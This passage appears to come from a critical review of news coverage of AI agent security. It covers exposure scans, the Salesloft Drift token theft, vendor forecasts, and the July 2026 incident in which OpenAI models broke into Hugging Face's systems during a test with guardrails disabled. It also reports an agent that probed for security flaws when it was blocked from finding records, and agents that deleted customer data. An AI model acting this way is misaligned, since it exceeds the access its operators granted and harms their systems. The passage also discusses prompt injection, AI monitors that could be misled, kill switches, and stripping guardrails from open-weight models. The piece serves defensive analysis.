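Exposure does not prove that an attacker can get in. Censys sends requests to internet addresses and examines the replies. In January, it looked for OpenClaw by searching for web pages whose titles named the agent's control panel. A match shows that a stranger can load the page, but most of the pages Censys found required a secret token to see or do anything. The hundreds of panels O'Reilly found were a more direct sign of danger because they lacked this protection.

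An outdated version isn't proof either. The flaw may be in a feature the owner has switched off, or an attacker may need an account to reach it. The machine may be an empty test installation or a decoy that researchers set up to attract hackers. Censys had a similar problem with the industrial equipment in its preview, and in August 2026 it removed some devices from the count after a closer inspection suggested they weren't real.

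For some products, though, exposure comes close to proof. Censys found that exposed installations of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had grown 169% in nine months. Several of Langflow's flaws let a stranger run commands without logging in, and four are on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Exposed installations of LiteLLM, which passes requests to models from different companies and holds an API key for each, nearly doubled. Attackers were already exploiting a LiteLLM flaw that requires no login. Sabin mentioned neither product, though they would have made a stronger case than the n8n total.

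This kind of scan also misses agents that only their owners can reach. OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so a careful user's copy would not appear in the count. It would still read that user's email, so a stranger could attempt a prompt injection by sending a message. Emily Austin, a researcher at Censys, told Sabin that companies should review, update and secure AI infrastructure like any other software. That would address most of the exposure Censys counted, but not prompt injection through email.

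### The Salesloft breach

The largest theft in this part of Sabin's coverage came through Salesloft's AI agent, before OpenClaw existed. In her newsletter of 9 September 2025, Sabin covered a prediction by the security executive John Watters that attackers would hijack companies' AI tools. She wrote that new products would try to detect such hijacking and that recent breaches of Salesloft's agent "underscore the point". She named four technology companies among the victims, including CyberArk, which sells security software.

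The agent was Drift, an AI chat tool that companies can connect to Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. Two weeks before Sabin's newsletter, Google published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which reports that attackers had stolen Drift's OAuth tokens, credentials that let one program into another without a password. It describes no prompt injection or other manipulation of the AI. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to query customers' Salesforce records directly and copy large amounts of data. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. They also used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

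Salesloft later explained part of how the attackers got the tokens. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not said how the attackers got into either the GitHub account or the cloud environment. Nothing known about the breach suggests that anyone tricked the model.

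Salesloft is therefore a poor example of what Watters predicted. The attackers bypassed the AI, so a product that monitors chatbots for strange behaviour would have had little to detect. Like Sabin, CyberScoop stressed the AI connection. The headline of its *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which describes the product accurately but can suggest that the AI was at fault.

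The breach is better evidence about non-human identities, the accounts, keys and credentials on a company network that belong to software rather than people. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably saw Drift as just an approved app inside Salesforce. But Salesloft kept the tokens in its own cloud, so a break-in there exposed its customers' Salesforce data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Any connected app could create this risk, with or without AI, but an agent tends to need access to more systems than a chat window does.

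Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, after finding that the theft went beyond Salesforce, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers also had to replace any passwords and keys in the stolen records, because those would keep working after Drift lost its access.

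## Warnings and forecasts from security executives

Four months before the Salesloft thefts, Axios published a warning about software with its own accounts on company networks. The warning was a forecast made in an interview, and much of the coverage of agents inside companies relies on similar statements. Security executives' expectations are worth knowing because they hear early what customers want and what competitors are building, but most of them also sell a remedy for the danger they describe.

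### Jason Clinton's AI employees

Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* reported in April 2025 that Anthropic expected AI "virtual employees" to begin working on corporate networks within the next year, according to Jason Clinton, its chief information security officer. On 22 April, the Axios newsletter *AI+* (2025) led with the Clinton interview under a heading about "non-human" identities.

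Clinton distinguished virtual employees from the agents of the time, which typically handled one specific task, such as responding to phishing alerts. A virtual employee would have its own memories, role in the company, and corporate account and password, and would work with far more autonomy.

Clinton said that many security problems remained unsolved, including how to protect an AI employee's account, what parts of the network it should reach and who should answer for what it does. In his example, an AI employee hacks the company's continuous integration system, where developers merge and test new code before release, while completing another task. A person who did that could expect punishment, but Clinton asked who would be responsible for an agent that had been running for a couple of weeks before doing so. He wanted tools that show what an AI employee's account is doing and a new class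 of account better suited to AI employees.

Giving an AI agent its own account would solve part of this problem. If an agent uses an accountant's login to copy the customer database overnight, the company's records will show that the accountant copied it. With a separate account, the records will identify the agent, but they won't establish whether the accountant who set the task, the manager who approved the access or the company that built the agent is to blame.

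Anthropic sells the models that would power these employees, so it had a commercial interest in forecasting their arrival. Some companies were eager to use AI in place of new staff. Nolan (2025), in *AI employees with 'memories' and company passwords are a year away*, pointed to Shopify, whose chief executive had told staff to show that AI couldn't do a job before asking to hire someone for it. But Axios also noted that Lattice, which makes software for managing staff performance, had proposed in 2024 to put AI bots on company organisation charts and quickly backed down after complaints.

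A year after the interview, Wilkins (2026) called the forecast "dead wrong" in *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be*, an article for the technology site Futurism. He cited security failures, publicity stunts and a study arguing that AI agents could never be reliable. This is evidence that agents worked badly, but Clinton had predicted that AI employees would arrive, not that they would work well.

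Agents had arrived by then, in some form. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (March 2026) reported that companies were letting agents send emails, move files and change live systems. Two months earlier, Axios had cited a McKinsey study in which 39% of companies said they had begun experimenting with them. These articles don't show companies routinely giving an agent a job and an account of its own. OpenClaw, the best-known agent of that winter, had a lasting memory but used its owner's logins. In July 2026, David Weston, who runs AI security at Microsoft, told Sabin that the company still had to "earn the right" to make its security agents more autonomous. Clinton was about right on when autonomous software would reach company networks, but too early in expecting it to work like an employee with its own account.

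Clinton was closer to right about the security questions than about the date. In March 2026, eleven months after he listed those questions, Nick Durkin, chief technology officer of Harness, which sells tools for releasing software, gave Axios a similar list. Durkin said that autonomy works only if it is clear who can act, what they may do and how the company tracks their decisions, and that most companies were still figuring that out.

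*Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026) describes an agent asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s. When it ran into obstacles, it tested for security flaws as another way to get the records. Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor, told Sabin that companies deploying agents would need robust monitoring to catch such behaviour. He also called the hacks he had seen "quite rudimentary". Many of the incidents in the article came from AI companies' own testing, so they don't show how often agents do this in an ordinary office.

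### What companies worry about when they deploy agents

Sabin moderated a panel with Clinton the week after the interview. In her newsletter of 6 May 2025, she reported Clinton's view that agents might soon manage other agents, and that every human employee might one day need management training to supervise them. Most of the rest of the item came from companies that sell identity security software, which controls who can log in to what.

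David Bradbury of Okta said that multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, does not work the same way for agents because a person has to click a button or type in a code. Jeff Shiner, chief executive of 1Password, stressed that agents work quickly and don't sleep. Kevin Bocek of CyberArk recommended a kill switch that revokes the authorisation of an agent and all its copies.

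Sabin judged that securing agents' identities would require little new invention, since companies already issue credentials to software, limit what it can reach and change its passwords. The apparent conflict with Clinton's list of unsolved problems arises because the two are discussing different parts of the job. Companies can use familiar methods to control whether an agent may open the payroll folder, but those methods are much less help in judging whether it has a good reason to email a file from that folder.

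AI agents can make harmful mistakes without being attacked. At a panel in October 2025, the head of an identity security company told Axios about agents that had accidentally cleared someone's calendar or deleted customer records. The account is second-hand and doesn't include company names.

Jérôme Robert, chief executive of Symbiotic Security, had found similar flaws in several AI coding tools. He told Sabin in April 2026 that the tools' makers mainly wanted developers to be productive. He said people would dislike having to approve each of an agent's actions. Bocek had said a year earlier that many security teams were not involved when their companies planned new agents.

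Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a March column addressed to company leaders, reported that Axios' own technology team considered unsupervised agents near sensitive information the biggest threat to the company. Axios was "scrambling" to finish a safe area where staff could experiment. This is more persuasive than a vendor's warning because Axios was a customer with no product to sell against the threat. The column also cited a Dark Reading poll in which 48% of cybersecurity professionals ranked agentic AI as the top route of attack for 2026. The poll measures what professionals fear, not how many attacks of this kind had taken place.

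### John Watters and the 2026 RSA Conference

John Watters, a former executive at Google's security company Mandiant, told Sabin in August 2025 that attackers would soon use AI to hijack the chatbots and agents that companies rely on. He expected products that defend against such attacks to dominate the show floor in March 2026 at the RSA Conference, the world's largest gathering of security experts. He called these products AI detection and response, or AI-DR.

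The name AI-DR is a play on endpoint detection and response, software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of a break-in. An AI-DR product would monitor a company's AI tools instead. It might raise an alarm if a customer-service bot that normally looks up deliveries began requesting staff salary data.

Sabin noted that Watters was "not exactly a neutral observer", since he was now chief executive of iCounter, a start-up building products for the threat he described. But she credited him with seeing the potential of bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, decades before they became common.

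Her other support for the forecast was weaker. Besides the Salesloft breach, in which the attackers bypassed the AI, she cited a Gartner report that start-ups in "AI-driven detection and response" had raised more than $730 million since 2022. That term normally means using AI to catch intruders, whereas Watters was talking about catching intruders who have taken over an AI. The funding therefore doesn't necessarily show that investors believe in what Watters described.

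Government Technology (2026) listed agent and identity security among the conference's top themes. TechTarget (2026) wrote that agentic AI dominated the event, with vendors struggling with AI use that companies couldn't see and with unsecured agents. Forrester's *RSAC 2026* (2026) also noted the attention to identity and attributed it to the number of breaches that begin with stolen or easily guessed credentials.

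Sabin did not mention Watters' label, AI-DR, in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026), written at the end of the conference. She described a market with no clear leader, in which Geordie AI, a start-up with an "agentic AI platform", won the main competition for new companies. A first-time visitor from a think tank found the products hard to tell apart, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). Watters was right that the security of companies' AI would be a main theme, but nothing in these accounts suggests that products for detecting hijacked AI stood out from the others.

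Even if the forecast had proved entirely correct, it would have been little evidence about hijackings. A trade show displays what vendors hope to sell, and a man building such a product is well placed to guess what his rivals will bring. Dave DeWalt, an investor on a panel that Sabin moderated at the show, estimated that 99% of the companies exhibiting there "will die" because competitors can now copy their features quickly.

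### Gartner's 40% estimate

In her newsletter of 3 February 2026, Sabin reported a Gartner estimate that employees' unauthorised use of AI will lead to data breaches at 40% of enterprises by 2030. Gartner's original prediction (2025) was broader, stating that more than 40% would have "security or compliance incidents" linked to unauthorised AI, known in the industry as shadow AI.

The change in wording matters because most people would take "data breach" to mean that an outsider saw the data. An employee who pastes a customer's contract into a chatbot the company has banned may well have caused a compliance incident, even if no outsider ever sees the contract.

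Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it reached the 40% figure. The closest supporting data is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, conducted from March to May 2025, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The forecast does not follow from this result. If breaking the company's AI policy is enough to count as a compliance incident, many enterprises may already have had one, and the forecast is too low. If an incident has to involve real harm, the survey can't be used to estimate how often prohibited use leads to one.

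Even taken at face value, the number is also less dramatic than it sounds. A 10% chance of an incident each year, independent from one year to the next, gives a 41% chance of at least one over five years. Gartner sells research and advice to the executives it was addressing, and it directed clients to a longer report. It recommended writing clear rules for AI tools, auditing their use regularly and checking the AI features of software the company buys, which are sensible steps whether the true figure is 20% or 60%.

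### Advice after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in which researchers had turned off the models' guardrails. A week later, Sabin asked security specialists what other organisations should do.

Chris Krebs, who led the US government's cybersecurity agency in the first Trump administration, said security leaders should go to their boards now. He told Sabin that a company could leave some repairs for later but needed to know whether it could detect an AI at work in its network and stop it quickly.

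The second question calls for something like Bocek's kill switch, but the company would have to do more. It can withdraw the credentials it gave its own agent, but an intruder's agent may be using a password stolen from an employee, and the company has to find out which password before it can cut the agent off. Andrew Rubin, who runs Illumio, told Sabin that organisations no longer have time to detect and investigate an attack before the damage is done. Illumio sells software that stops intruders from spreading through a network, a product that appeals most to customers who share his view.

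Andrew Jones, co-founder of the security company Adaptive Security, made the more modest recommendation that companies limit what their agents can reach and keep logs of what the agents do. The logs can help people spot suspicious activity if someone reviews them. These measures correspond to Clinton's questions about access and visibility, but do not address the question of responsibility. Neither requires buying a new kind of product.

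In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whose company sells both AI agents and security software, called for systems that people can observe, test and always contain. In the same newsletter, Sabin quoted Zibi Braniecki, a researcher at Perplexity, who told her that "a knob of 'on-off'" could not solve the problem. His team was working on finer control over what agents can access, and on separate AI systems to monitor them and flag unauthorised actions. Those monitors may have weaknesses too, because if prompt injection is still unsolved, as OpenAI's Dane Stuckey conceded, text that misleads an agent might also mislead its monitor.

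### Open-weight models and stolen weights

The specialists Sabin consulted in July also warned about open-weight models. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity courses, told Sabin that stripping the guardrails from an open model is "trivial". Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs, a security vendor, said that leading AI companies can put filters in front of dangerous capabilities, but nobody can impose them on the open-weight models that follow a few months later or on copies people have already downloaded. Arkose Labs later promoted his remarks on its website in *The OpenAI Hack Exposes a Widening AI Defense Gap*.

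Lee's point about guardrails is already true of any model that people can download. The warning that open models will be able to repeat the Hugging Face intrusion within months is a forecast, which Sabin attributed to unnamed experts without giving test results. But she did report Lee's view that open models had already been formidable at hacking a year earlier.

Lee and Teruel were talking about weights that a developer has chosen to publish. Theft is a separate danger, mainly for closed models, whose developers rely on keeping the weights private. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels", because a thief who copies them gets the benefit of all the money and computing power spent on training. Better security at the company would help against theft, but it makes no difference to a model that anyone may download.

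Sabin's 7 April 2026 article "Hackers target AI IP" covered two cases from the previous week involving AI companies' secrets. Anthropic had accidentally leaked part of the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. Meta had paused work with Mercor, a contractor that prepares training data for AI companies, after a breach at Mercor raised fears that the data had leaked.

Neither case involved a reported loss of weights. Training data could help a competitor build a model, but the competitor would still have to pay for the training. The Claude Code leak let hackers look for bugs in the program, and the security company Zscaler found some of them passing off malware as copies of it. Someone with the genuine code could study how the agent works, but would still need Anthropic's servers to run Claude.
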